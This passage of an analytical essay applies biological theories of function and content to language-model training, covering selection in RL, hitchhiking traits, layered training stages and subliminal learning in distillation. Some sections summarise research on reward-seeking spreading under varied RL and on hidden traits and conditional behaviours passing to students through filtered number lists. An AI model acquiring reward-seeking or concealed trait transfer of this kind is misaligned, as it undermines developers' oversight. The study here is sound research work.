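One version of reinforcement learning, the natural policy gradient, gives exactly this rate. The average reward equals p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.16. The natural gradient divides this by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to z and here also equals p(1 − p). So z rises at a rate of 1. Since p changes by 0.16 for each unit of z, p rises at a rate of 0.16. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, credit Raab and colleagues with connecting the replicator equation to natural gradient learning in 2022.

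Without the division, z rises at a rate of 0.16 and p at 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. The ordinary gradient is just slower when there are two responses, but with three it can also point in the opposite direction. In the table, each response has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities always add up to 1.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate under the ordinary gradient |
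|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.180 | +0.079 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | +0.030 | −0.002 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.210 | −0.077 |

B is as good as A and better than average, but it loses probability because A's score rises much faster. Real networks are more complicated because different responses depend on the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to that probability times an "evolution advantage". The evolution advantage depends on the rewards of other responses and on how strongly training on each of them affects this response.

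These are departures from the simplest selection equation, but not necessarily from selection. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, the fitness of Doves also depends on how many Hawks there are. The dependence has a different cause in a network, where strengthening one response can directly strengthen another that received no reward.

The comparison is useful for prediction. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts which behaviours will spread in reinforcement learning from how common they are after supervised fine-tuning and how much advantage they have under the reward, roughly the two factors in p × (r − r̄). It also predicts that the average reward will rise in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. In the two-response example, the replicator equation gives a rise of 0.16, the variance of the rewards. A common training method divides each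 reward signal by the standard deviation, which changes the rise to 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, equal to the standard deviation. Predicted and actual gains in individual parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 training runs.

### Traits that spread without earning anything

A response has many properties, and training strengthens all of them together. Soubki and colleagues track this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

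ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, T is its average over all responses, and ω is a response's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose that in the two-response example, the rewarded response opens with "Well" and the other does not. If a training step raises the rewarded response's probability from 0.2 to 0.216, ω is 1.08 for that response and 0.98 for the other, and the covariance is 0.016. Openings with "Well" have become 1.6 percentage points more common, although the reward did not depend on the opening word. The second term covers changes in the trait while the response stays the same. It is zero for an opening word but can be nonzero for the activity of a feature that training revises.

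The equation is an identity, so it holds for any such change in probabilities, including those caused by supervised fine-tuning. Soubki and colleagues find that their estimates closely match the measured changes. This shows that they can estimate the terms well from samples, but not that training is like evolution in any deeper way.

A covariance also doesn't distinguish a trait that causes the reward from one that only accompanies it. Philosophers of biology call the first selection for a trait and the second mere selection of it, and only the first gives the trait a function. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training spreads or suppresses it without the reward explicitly targeting it. One of their examples is the floppy ears that developed in foxes a Soviet geneticist bred only for tameness. Their other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, is weaker. They take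 the tail to accompany fitness without causing it, but in the field experiment they cite, males whose tails researchers had lengthened with glued-on feathers had more mating success, which suggests selection for long tails.

The same problem affects their experiment on hints. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test, but when they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, hints had almost no effect by the end.

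The hint-following that Soubki and colleagues studied could have the function of producing correct answers, although they treat it as a hitchhiker because the reward isn't defined in terms of hints. Their example question has four options, so a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, and following a hint that is right half the time doubles that rate. Hint-following therefore earned reward, and training selected for it. This was not the case for the hint-following that Gupta and colleagues found, which appeared after training on examples without hints.

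Researchers therefore need to know why a trait spreads as well as how much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address those behind an unwanted trait. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

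If training is divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them earns reward in a tenth of the training, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn it throughout. The general strategy can therefore win even if it starts out much rarer. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. For questions of function, van der Weij and colleagues improve on the Price equation by trying to identify the pressure that makes a behaviour spread. But we can know why a behaviour spread without knowing which internal features training favoured.

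### From responses to features

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features in the twelfth layer of a small Qwen base model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. They trained only later layers, so each feature's response to a given text could not change. Even so, the features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active on average, those that correlated with wrong answers became less active, and the control features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The correlation between the Price estimates and the changes at each step was 0.98.

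The features became more or less active because the model was writing different text. A rise in a feature's activity on a model's own outputs therefore doesn't show that training revised the feature. It also doesn't show that the feature gained a new function, since a feature might be active during correct answers without helping to produce them.

Selection of a response, a weight or a feature thus doesn't imply selection of the other two. Training can make a response more common without favouring everything about it. It can preserve or change a weight because of the weight's effect on the loss. A feature differs from both because it is a pattern that the network computes anew for each text. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights but look for content in these temporary patterns, so they need some way to connect the two.

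The gradient partly connects a feature's effect on the output to changes in the weights that compute it. To adjust those weights, training calculates how the loss would change if the feature were more or less active. If the feature has no effect on the output, this derivative is zero, even if the feature is closely correlated with success. If it does have an effect, training can strengthen, change or preserve the weights because of that effect. Selection then acts on the feature itself, which could give the feature a function directly.

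In the experiment with 15 features, the early layers were frozen, so the features would have survived whether or not they were useful. Training could select new links from them to later layers, but on a strict selected-effect theory the features themselves gained no new function, because their new effects played no part in their persistence. On Dretske's theory, they could have gained one if training formed a link because of what a feature indicated. Ordinary post-training usually leaves the early layers free to change, but if it barely changes the weights behind a feature, the two theories may still differ on whether the feature gained a new function.

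Dividing the network differently would change the answer. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. One example is a rule that makes a robot grab trash when its trash classifier becomes active. If the classifier and its link to the grabbing routine count as one pattern, then training that creates the link has selected the whole pattern. This is Schwartz's problem of how to divide an animal into traits, and selection of the whole pattern does not show that the classifier has a new function of its own.

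On Millikan's account of derived functions, a feature can also get a function from the weights that produce it. If training selected those weights because producing the feature improved answers, each occurrence of the feature has the derived function of improving answers, even on new text. Weights that only read the feature do not produce it, so a new readout gives the feature no derived function, just as the heron's habit of spreading its wings gives the wing none.

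## When training stages are layered, which one fixes what a feature represents?

If what a feature represents depends on what training selected it for, a theory of content has to specify which training stages count. Philosophers have mostly argued about whole models, particularly about whether a base model's states represent anything beyond text. We can draw several rules for a single feature from their arguments, but these rules conflict when post-training leaves the feature unchanged.

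### What pretraining can select for

In 2021 the philosopher Butlin argued that predicting words is a purely linguistic task, so a model trained only to do this represents words and not the things they stand for. Grindrod (2024) defends this view of pretraining in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, but notes that Butlin has since modified it. Grindrod imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on enough text in this language would presumably predict it well and write convincing new text, so success at prediction doesn't require a connection to anything outside the text.

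A model of ordinary text might still predict the text partly by tracking what it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). According to Grindrod, they at first seemed to share the doubts about pretraining and suggested that fine-tuning, examples in a prompt, or records of games might make up for what it lacks. A revised version of the paper argues in full that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough.

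The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. The second is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards only predicting tokens.

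They answer that a model can have an ultimate function as well as this immediate one. There are far more possible descriptions than situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation, and each can be described in 10,000 ways. A model that memorises descriptions must store 10 million, while a model that works out the situation needs only the 1,000 kinds and some rules for describing them. Training should therefore favour internal states that track situations. The best evidence comes from the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in its activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

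Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for limited domains, such as games with fixed rules, and with good reason. A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, so a state that tracks the board described by the text also tracks the real one. Ordinary text, however, can describe things that never happened. A house fire in a novel leads to many of the same words as a house fire in the news, so a feature that responds to both is more useful for prediction than one that ignores the novel. The argument makes it plausible that pretraining selects features for tracking described situations, but a further argument is needed to show that it selects them for tracking actual ones.

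### What human feedback adds

Preference tuning may supply the missing connection to the world. In an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière, judges compare pairs of responses only on truthfulness, and DPO then makes the more truthful responses more likely. Judges prefer a true answer to a fluent falsehood, so success depends on how the world is. They conclude that training selects the internal states that help the model answer truthfully, and selects them because they carry information about the world.

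The philosopher Iwan Williams reaches a similar conclusion in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* by asking which outputs training would have selected against. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people didn't hear about it and went on writing "Warsaw". For a base model, "Warsaw" would still be the right prediction, so pretraining would not select against it, but human feedback could if the raters knew about the move.

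A change in what counts as success could change what an internal structure represents, even if the structure stays the same. Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers shift a model's internal map of countries and capitals slightly, either toward the real pairs or toward the pairs that occur together most often in text, such as Australia and Sydney, and see which shift helps the model more. A shift helps a base model if it improves text prediction, and helps a model tuned on human feedback if it leads to more true answers. The same map might therefore represent word statistics in the base model and real capitals in the tuned one. Williams allows that a base model could also use a map of real capitals to produce probable text, for example by starting from the right answer and then imitating a writer who is bad at geography.

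Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, draw the line between the stages a little differently. They argue that the outputs of a model without fine-tuning don't have the function of describing anything, but that tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may give them this function. *Are language models rational?* argues that fine-tuning can turn states into beliefs. If so, a feature could keep its content through fine-tuning and change only its status, from a mere representation to part of a belief.

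Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a language model's internal states have content, since it is not what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate, since many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without such states. This answers Grindrod's objection, but if fine-tuning leaves a feature unchanged, it is still unclear in what sense fine-tuning selected it.

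Researchers also dispute what human feedback selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that pretrained features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs rather than the world. A simple calculation supports the claim about beliefs. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about household dangers and misjudge 50 of them. A model that prefers answers that fit the facts agrees with the raters on 950 pairs, while one that prefers answers that fit the raters' beliefs agrees on all 1,000, so the feedback rewards matching their beliefs in the 50 cases where beliefs and facts differ.

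Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes the related objection that language models only borrow their connection to the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the good reply that most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. This explains how content can pass from one mind to another system. It is a weaker answer to the argument about beliefs, because it doesn't explain why training would select a feature for tracking the truth when tracking the raters' opinions earns more reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards avoids this problem by replacing the raters with a program, such as one that checks the state of a game, but the program may contain errors that a model can learn to exploit.

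### A danger feature in three stages

For example, a feature might respond to descriptions of physical danger, such as a gas leak or a house fire. During pretraining, it helps the model predict words such as "ran" and "injured". During preference tuning, raters favour answers that warn users who are in danger, so training links the feature to warnings. Developers then use reinforcement learning on text adventure games, where a program gives a reward if the model's character reaches the exit alive. This training also links the feature to the choice of route. The feature keeps the same direction and triggers throughout.

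A novelist then gives the model a chapter about a house fire and asks it to correct the punctuation. The danger feature activates, although nobody is in danger. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the feature represents.

The table applies five rules to this case, all drawn from the debates about biological functions and mental content. The verdicts are inferences from the rules, not claims their defenders have made about language models.

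| Rule | What decides the content | What the danger feature represents | Is it mistaken about the novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First selection | Pretraining | "Words about harm are likely here" or "this text describes danger" | No |
| Latest selection | The games | "The model's character is in danger" | Yes |
| Maintenance selection | Every stage that removed worse versions of the feature | Depends on which stages did so, and why | Depends on the same facts |
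| Needs of the consumer | What each later part of the network needs in order to succeed | Possibly different things for prediction, warnings and routes | Not for prediction, but perhaps for warnings |
| Producing mechanism | What training selected the weights behind the feature for | The same as under first selection, unless a later stage maintained those weights for something else | Probably not |

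The first-selection rule is simple and keeps a feature's content stable. But under this rule, a feature could never come to represent anything new, even if every later model depended on it for warnings. The rule also leaves the dispute about pretraining unresolved, which is why the table gives two possible contents.

Under the latest-selection rule, each new stage can replace the feature's content. If developers added a final stage of mathematics problems and the danger feature did nothing during it, the feature would end up with no content. A defender of the rule could count only the stages that selected the feature, but would need a way to identify them. The latest selection might also happen after training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that when a prompt contains worked examples, the model may in effect select activation patterns that suit the task while its weights stay the same.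 The content of the danger feature could then change from one conversation to the next.

Griffiths favours recent selection less drastically, counting selection within the time a useless trait would normally take to start wasting away. At the rate of weight decay in the earlier example, an unused weight would take about 105,000 steps to lose a tenth of its size. If post-training lasts a few thousand steps, this period reaches far back into pretraining, so selection for prediction still counts. The period would be shorter if updates for other purposes tended to damage unused features, as mutations damage unused organs.

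The consumer rule most clearly allows later training to change the content of a feature it leaves untouched. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, illustrates the rule with monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm. The alarm is true when running up a tree helps the monkey survive. Similarly, warnings succeed when a user is in danger, and a careful choice of route succeeds when the model's character is in danger. Training linked the danger feature to these two behaviors because they succeeded in those circumstances, so it could give the feature two new contents without changing the feature itself.

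The prediction task might give the danger feature yet another content. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that represents each word as a list of numbers. Mallory argues that these lists both describe the contexts in which words appear and direct what happens next. If the same is true of features in a language model, the part of the network that predicts words would use the danger feature as a description of the text.

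However, a new consumer doesn't always require a new content. Suppose the danger feature has the value d, another feature with the value f responds to fiction, and the model gives a warning when

d − f > 0.5

For a real fire, d is 1 and f is 0, so the model warns the user. For the novelist's chapter, both are 1, so the difference is 0 and the model works on the punctuation without giving a warning. The warnings now work even if the danger feature represents only that the text describes danger, because the other feature tracks whether the danger is real. In this case, rerouting has changed how the danger feature is used, but it gives us no clear reason to say that what the feature represents has changed.

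Under the rule about the producing mechanism, each activation of the danger feature gets its function from the weights that compute it, as the pattern on a chameleon's skin gets its function from the mechanism that moves the pigment. Pretraining selected these weights for their contribution to prediction, and preference tuning only linked the existing feature to warnings. Someone might reply that the whole training procedure is the producer, and that developers use it to make models that give good warnings. On Roloff's account, however, preference tuning would then have to produce good warnings by first making the danger feature, which it did not do.

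### Would training have repaired the feature?

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose something close to the maintenance rule in a 2026 blog post about their paper. They write that states helping a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry matters to success. If this is right, fine-tuning can select a feature without changing it, much as natural selection can keep a wing the same by removing worse wings. But a feature's persistence is weak evidence that it persisted for this reason.

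Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights. One went through pretraining and preference tuning, while the other went through pretraining only and reached those weights by coincidence. They conclude that states grounded by preference tuning in the first model are ungrounded in the second. If preference tuning did not change the danger feature, then pretraining produced that feature's weights in both models, and tuning can affect its content only by building a new consumer for it or by maintaining it.

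Williams's question about outputs suggests a test for maintenance: whether preference tuning would have corrected the danger feature if it had been worse, and what would have caused the correction. The classic method of preference tuning maximises J = E[r] − β · KL, the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model's outputs. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning but still has much in common with the base model. Training can correct a damaged feature only if the damage lowers J and training can change the weights involved.

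Ignore the penalty for a moment, and let g be how strongly the feature responds to danger, with 1 as the strength that pretraining gave it. Here are two ways in which the average reward might depend on g:

E[r] = 0.8

E[r] = 0.8 − (1 − g)²

At g = 1, the slope is zero in both cases, so training doesn't change the feature. If damage reduces g to 0.8, the slope is still zero in the flat case, and the feature stays damaged. In the curved case, the slope is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so training raises g back toward 1. A feature that training leaves unchanged may therefore be irrelevant to the reward, or the reward may be keeping it at its current value. The test requires a damaged copy because the undamaged feature's gradient is zero either way.

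The penalty can also hold a feature in place. Suppose a certain kind of damage lowers the average reward by 0.001 and increases the departure from the starting model by 0.05, and β is 0.1. Then J falls by

0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.006

Training would have a reason to undo the damage, but five sixths of the fall comes from the penalty. The penalty favours whatever the starting model did, so it would protect a habit of giving useless warnings just as well as a habit of giving useful ones. Arguably, the penalty maintains the feature for its old effects on the model's outputs, because it preserves those effects. That would support the view that the feature keeps its content from an earlier stage rather than gaining new content from the raters' preferences. The protection is also limited, because the method usually measures the penalty on the model's responses to the tuning prompts, and some of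 the feature's old effects may never appear in those responses.

Sometimes a feature survives training only because developers froze the weights that compute it, as Soubki and colleagues did with the early layers in one experiment. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, in which developers connect an image encoder to a frozen language model. They conclude that the combined system inherits whatever grounding the language model already had. Their conclusion fits the maintenance rule, because training that cannot change a feature cannot correct it either. The consumer rule could still assign the frozen feature a new content if training built a new part that read it.

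Even when the weights are free to change, there may be no effective gradient. The feature may not affect the reward, all responses to a prompt may receive the same reward, or the tuning data may contain no prompts about danger. The updates may also be too small to change the stored weights, as Miahi and Belilovsky found in reinforcement learning. In each case, a damaged feature would stay damaged even if it would have been useful for warnings.

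Researchers could try to separate these causes by damaging the feature in several copies of a model and repeating the preference tuning. In some copies they would turn off the penalty, and in some they would also block the link from the feature to warnings.

| What preserved the original feature | What should happen to damaged copies | Did tuning maintain it for warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for good warnings | They recover without the penalty, but not if the link to warnings is blocked | Yes |
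| Reward for some other effect | They recover without the penalty, even if the link to warnings is blocked | No |
| The penalty | They recover only with the penalty | No |
| Frozen weights or no effective gradient | They stay damaged | No |

Several causes can operate together, and the copies would then recover at different speeds or to different degrees. Nadaf also intervened during training, but kept removing the persona directions throughout, so they could not recover.

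### Which damage is the right damage?

A feature that only responds more weakly may be a poor test, because training can strengthen its readout instead of repairing it. Suppose the warning score is w × g, where w is the strength of the readout, and the reward is highest when the score is 1. Damage reduces g to 0.8 while w is still 1. If training adjusts both in small steps at the same learning rate, they end up at about

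g = 0.91 and w = 1.09

The warnings are as good as before, but the feature has recovered only a little over half of what it lost. A different learning rate for the readout would give a different result. Incomplete recovery therefore doesn't show that the feature was unimportant for warnings.

A better test would change what the feature responds to. If a damaged copy of the feature ignores gas leaks, its value for a gas leak is zero, and no readout weight can turn that into a warning. Training would have to restore the response or use another feature that responds to gas leaks. A language model may well have others, so a failure to recover the original response could mean that the feature was replaceable rather than useless.

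The choice of damage also affects what the experiment can show about what the feature represents. One damaged copy of the feature might ignore gas leaks, and another might ignore fires in novels. Both would make prediction worse, because both miss descriptions of danger. But the copy that ignores fires in novels may be better for warnings, since it won't cause the model to warn a novelist about an imaginary fire. If preference tuning repaired the response to gas leaks but not the response to fires in novels, that would be good evidence that it selects for responses to real danger. If it repaired both, even without the penalty, the reward would seem to favour responses to described danger in general.

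This resembles Schwartz's problem with the feathers, where the function depended on which variants happened to occur and what killed them. Experimenters can choose the variants, but the original training run may not have contained any of them. A strict selected-effect theory requires actual selection, so it isn't enough to show that training would have repaired the feature. The random choice of examples in each batch moves a model's weights a little. If some of these movements made the danger feature worse, and later updates reversed them because the warnings got worse, there was actual maintenance selection, which could not have happened if the stored weights never moved.

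Under Griffiths' account, the experiment could still count, because he includes selection that would have occurred if variants had not been unusually scarce. It is hard to say whether variants are unusually scarce in a network, since there is no normal mutation rate for comparison. Either way, the experiment would need the original prompts, rewards and settings, because a different reward might repair a feature that the original reward would have left damaged.

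### Can a feature represent several things at once?

Suppose the tests show that pretraining maintained the danger feature for prediction and that preference tuning maintained it for warnings. Under the maintenance rule, the feature then has both functions, and neither necessarily replaced the other. On the novelist's chapter, the feature does what prediction requires but not what warnings require, so we could call it correct for prediction and mistaken for warnings.

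Ground squirrels, for example, might overhear the monkeys' leopard alarm and hide in their burrows, which is the right response to any large predator. If the caller has actually seen a lion, the monkeys may respond wrongly, but hiding is still right for the squirrels. On the consumer rule, the alarm can then be false for the monkeys and true for the squirrels. A stricter rule might require that the caller and the listener evolved to cooperate, so the alarm would have no content for the squirrels. Under a similar restriction, the danger feature would have a content for warnings only if training had shaped or maintained it for that use, so the question about repair would matter for the consumer rule too.

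Even for a single consumer, the training history may not determine exactly what a feature represents. The warnings could depend on a feature that represents "the user is in danger", "the user describes danger" or "a rater would think the user is in danger". Training can favour one of these over the others only if some of its examples distinguish them. The 50 comparisons in which the raters were wrong distinguish danger from what raters believe about danger. If the raters had never been wrong, or if the model had never been tuned on those questions, the reward would have been the same whether the feature represented danger or raters' beliefs about it.

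It matters whether the danger feature represents described danger or real danger, because the answer determines where the error is when the model needlessly warns the novelist. If the feature represents described danger, the error is in the readout, and a developer should look for a missing connection to a feature for fiction. If it represents real danger, the error is in the feature itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that traditional worries about determinate content are misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, which is reasonable in cases where the candidate contents make no difference to any explanation.

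The right content may also have no simple name. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or fully "alien", because training selects for prediction, reward or control and need not divide the world as people do. A researcher might choose the label "physical danger" after reading texts that activate the feature, but the feature might track a mixture of injury, urgency and certain writing styles that was useful in all three stages. If so, every candidate in the table may be only an approximation.

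Another response is to give up the idea that training history determines content. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. On this account, forming these plates was the minerals' function, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

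If a gas company uses our model to answer emergency messages, the danger feature's function would be to carry information about dangers facing customers. If a publisher uses the same model to edit thrillers, the feature's function might be to carry information about danger in the story, and its response to the novelist's chapter would be correct. This account suits researchers who study a model's internal states to predict how it will fail in its present job. They also wouldn't need the repair experiments, since the feature's contribution to that job doesn't depend on why training preserved it. The two models with identical weights would have the same contents, provided that people use them in the same way.

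The drawback is that a feature's content can change even if the network doesn't. The gas company and the publisher could use the same copy of the model at the same moment, and the danger feature would represent different things in their conversations. A developer could then change what a feature represents by finding a new customer, without any post-training.

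## What do the features of a distilled model inherit from its teacher?

The stages that shaped the danger feature were all part of one model's training, but distillation involves two models. Developers might reward a teacher for correct answers and then train a student only to imitate the teacher's solutions. If a feature's content depends on what training selected it for, the student's features might inherit the content of the teacher's features, or they might only track what the teacher would write.

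### Three ways to pass on what a model has learned

The simplest way to transfer a model's features to another model is to copy its weights, which copies every feature and its connections to the rest of the network. Developers do this whenever they back up a model or start fine-tuning from a released one.

Developers can also train a student to match the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every token v a probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v). The usual loss is the average over all positions of

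KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The student's first choice matches the teacher's, but the loss, KL(p_T ‖ p_S), is still about 0.07 because the student gives the third token too much probability. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) mostly uses the reverse divergence, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), on text that the student writes and the teacher only scores.

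If the student trains only on the teacher's text, its target at each position is the single token v* that the teacher sampled, and the loss is −log p_S(v*). This is supervised fine-tuning on model-written text. Averaged over many samples, the loss equals KL(p_T ‖ p_S) plus a term that doesn't depend on the student, so it pushes the student toward the teacher's probabilities, but it needs many more examples than training on those probabilities directly.

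Both kinds of imitation copy the teacher's outputs without determining which features the student uses to produce them. Those features depend largely on the model the student starts from. DeepSeek's distilled models started from Llama and Qwen models with their own pretraining, and the direction that Ward and colleagues linked to backtracking was already in base Llama. Imitation still seems to have changed much else in the model, since steering the base model recovered only about 11 per cent of the gain for models trained by imitation, compared with 76 per cent for those trained by reinforcement learning alone.

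### Traits that travel through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible relation to it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The teacher and student start as the same model. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Afterward, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

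The strength of the effect varies widely with how the student is trained. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 per cent of the time with a rank-one adapter. The 87 per cent is close to a maximum, because Feng and colleagues report the learning rate that produced the strongest trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaks at middling ranks and disappears in full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank one and declined steadily as rank increased. Transfer also increased with more data and with penalties on the size of the update. Perhaps a student that can change only a little is more likely to find the one small change that altered the teacher's numbers.

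How often a student shows the trait can also depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student, under its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. At one adapter rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

Students can acquire conditional behaviours as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French, and never did so when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. A student trained on sampled numbers rather than probabilities reached at most 17 per cent, with 50 times as many lists.

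Another teacher learned the input-output rule of a small random neural network, a rule that could not have been in the starting model's pretraining data. Its student trained on word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. A student that trained on the teacher's sampled words learned the answer format but none of the rule.

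### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the first step of a student's training. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, and the student's first step toward them is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's step is

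Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's step improved a skill, a small enough step by the student also improves it, or at least does not harm it to first order.

Suppose a hidden weight w feeds two outputs, 2w for a useful task and 0.5w for an irrelevant one. Training on the useful task raises the teacher's w from 1 to 1.2, so its outputs become 2.4 and 0.6. A student with the same fixed readouts, trained to match only the irrelevant output, also moves w to 1.2, and its useful-task output becomes 2.4. But a student whose irrelevant output is −0.5w has to move w to −1.2, which makes its useful-task output −2.4. The skill transfers only if both of the student's readouts use w the same way the teacher's do.

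In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested how far this reasoning extends beyond the first step. They repeated an experiment in which a small network has ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

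The student's training steps were almost at right angles to those that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight overlap at every step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student matched the three outputs just as well. The student could therefore learn to imitate those outputs without learning to recognise digits.

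The theorem holds only near the shared starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that small networks learned more as the teacher moved away from its starting weights, but less once it had moved very far.

A student can inherit its teacher's preference even if the two models don't share a starting point. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students from small base models on number lists and compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students.

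| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore does occur, but it is usually slight and may be even weaker for skills. Dubiński and colleagues raised a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent by training it on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5 per cent after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

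When a student is trained to match its teacher's probabilities, some of the transfer between models may not be strictly subliminal, because the student may see the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from one version of the loss, almost nothing transferred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

### What the student picks up

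Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a direction. They computed two vectors:

v_teacher = (mean state with the trait prompt) − (mean state with a neutral prompt)

v_student = (mean state of the trained student) − (mean state of the starting model)

v_teacher and v_student pointed in similar directions. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's states as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's change along v_student removed more than half of the trait. The trait did not transfer at all for animals whose vectors could not steer the starting model.

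On this account, a cat vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes every mention of cats, but training on the numbers still pushes the student toward the vector, and so toward the preference. Adding the vector to the starting model already produces the preference, so the readout existed before distillation. Training makes the direction more active, as it did with the toxic persona feature, and this is closer to revision than to rerouting.

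Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in the numbers to a concentrated set of positions, where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that in an average sequence from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens account for about two thirds of the difference in the sequence's likelihood under biased and neutral prompts.

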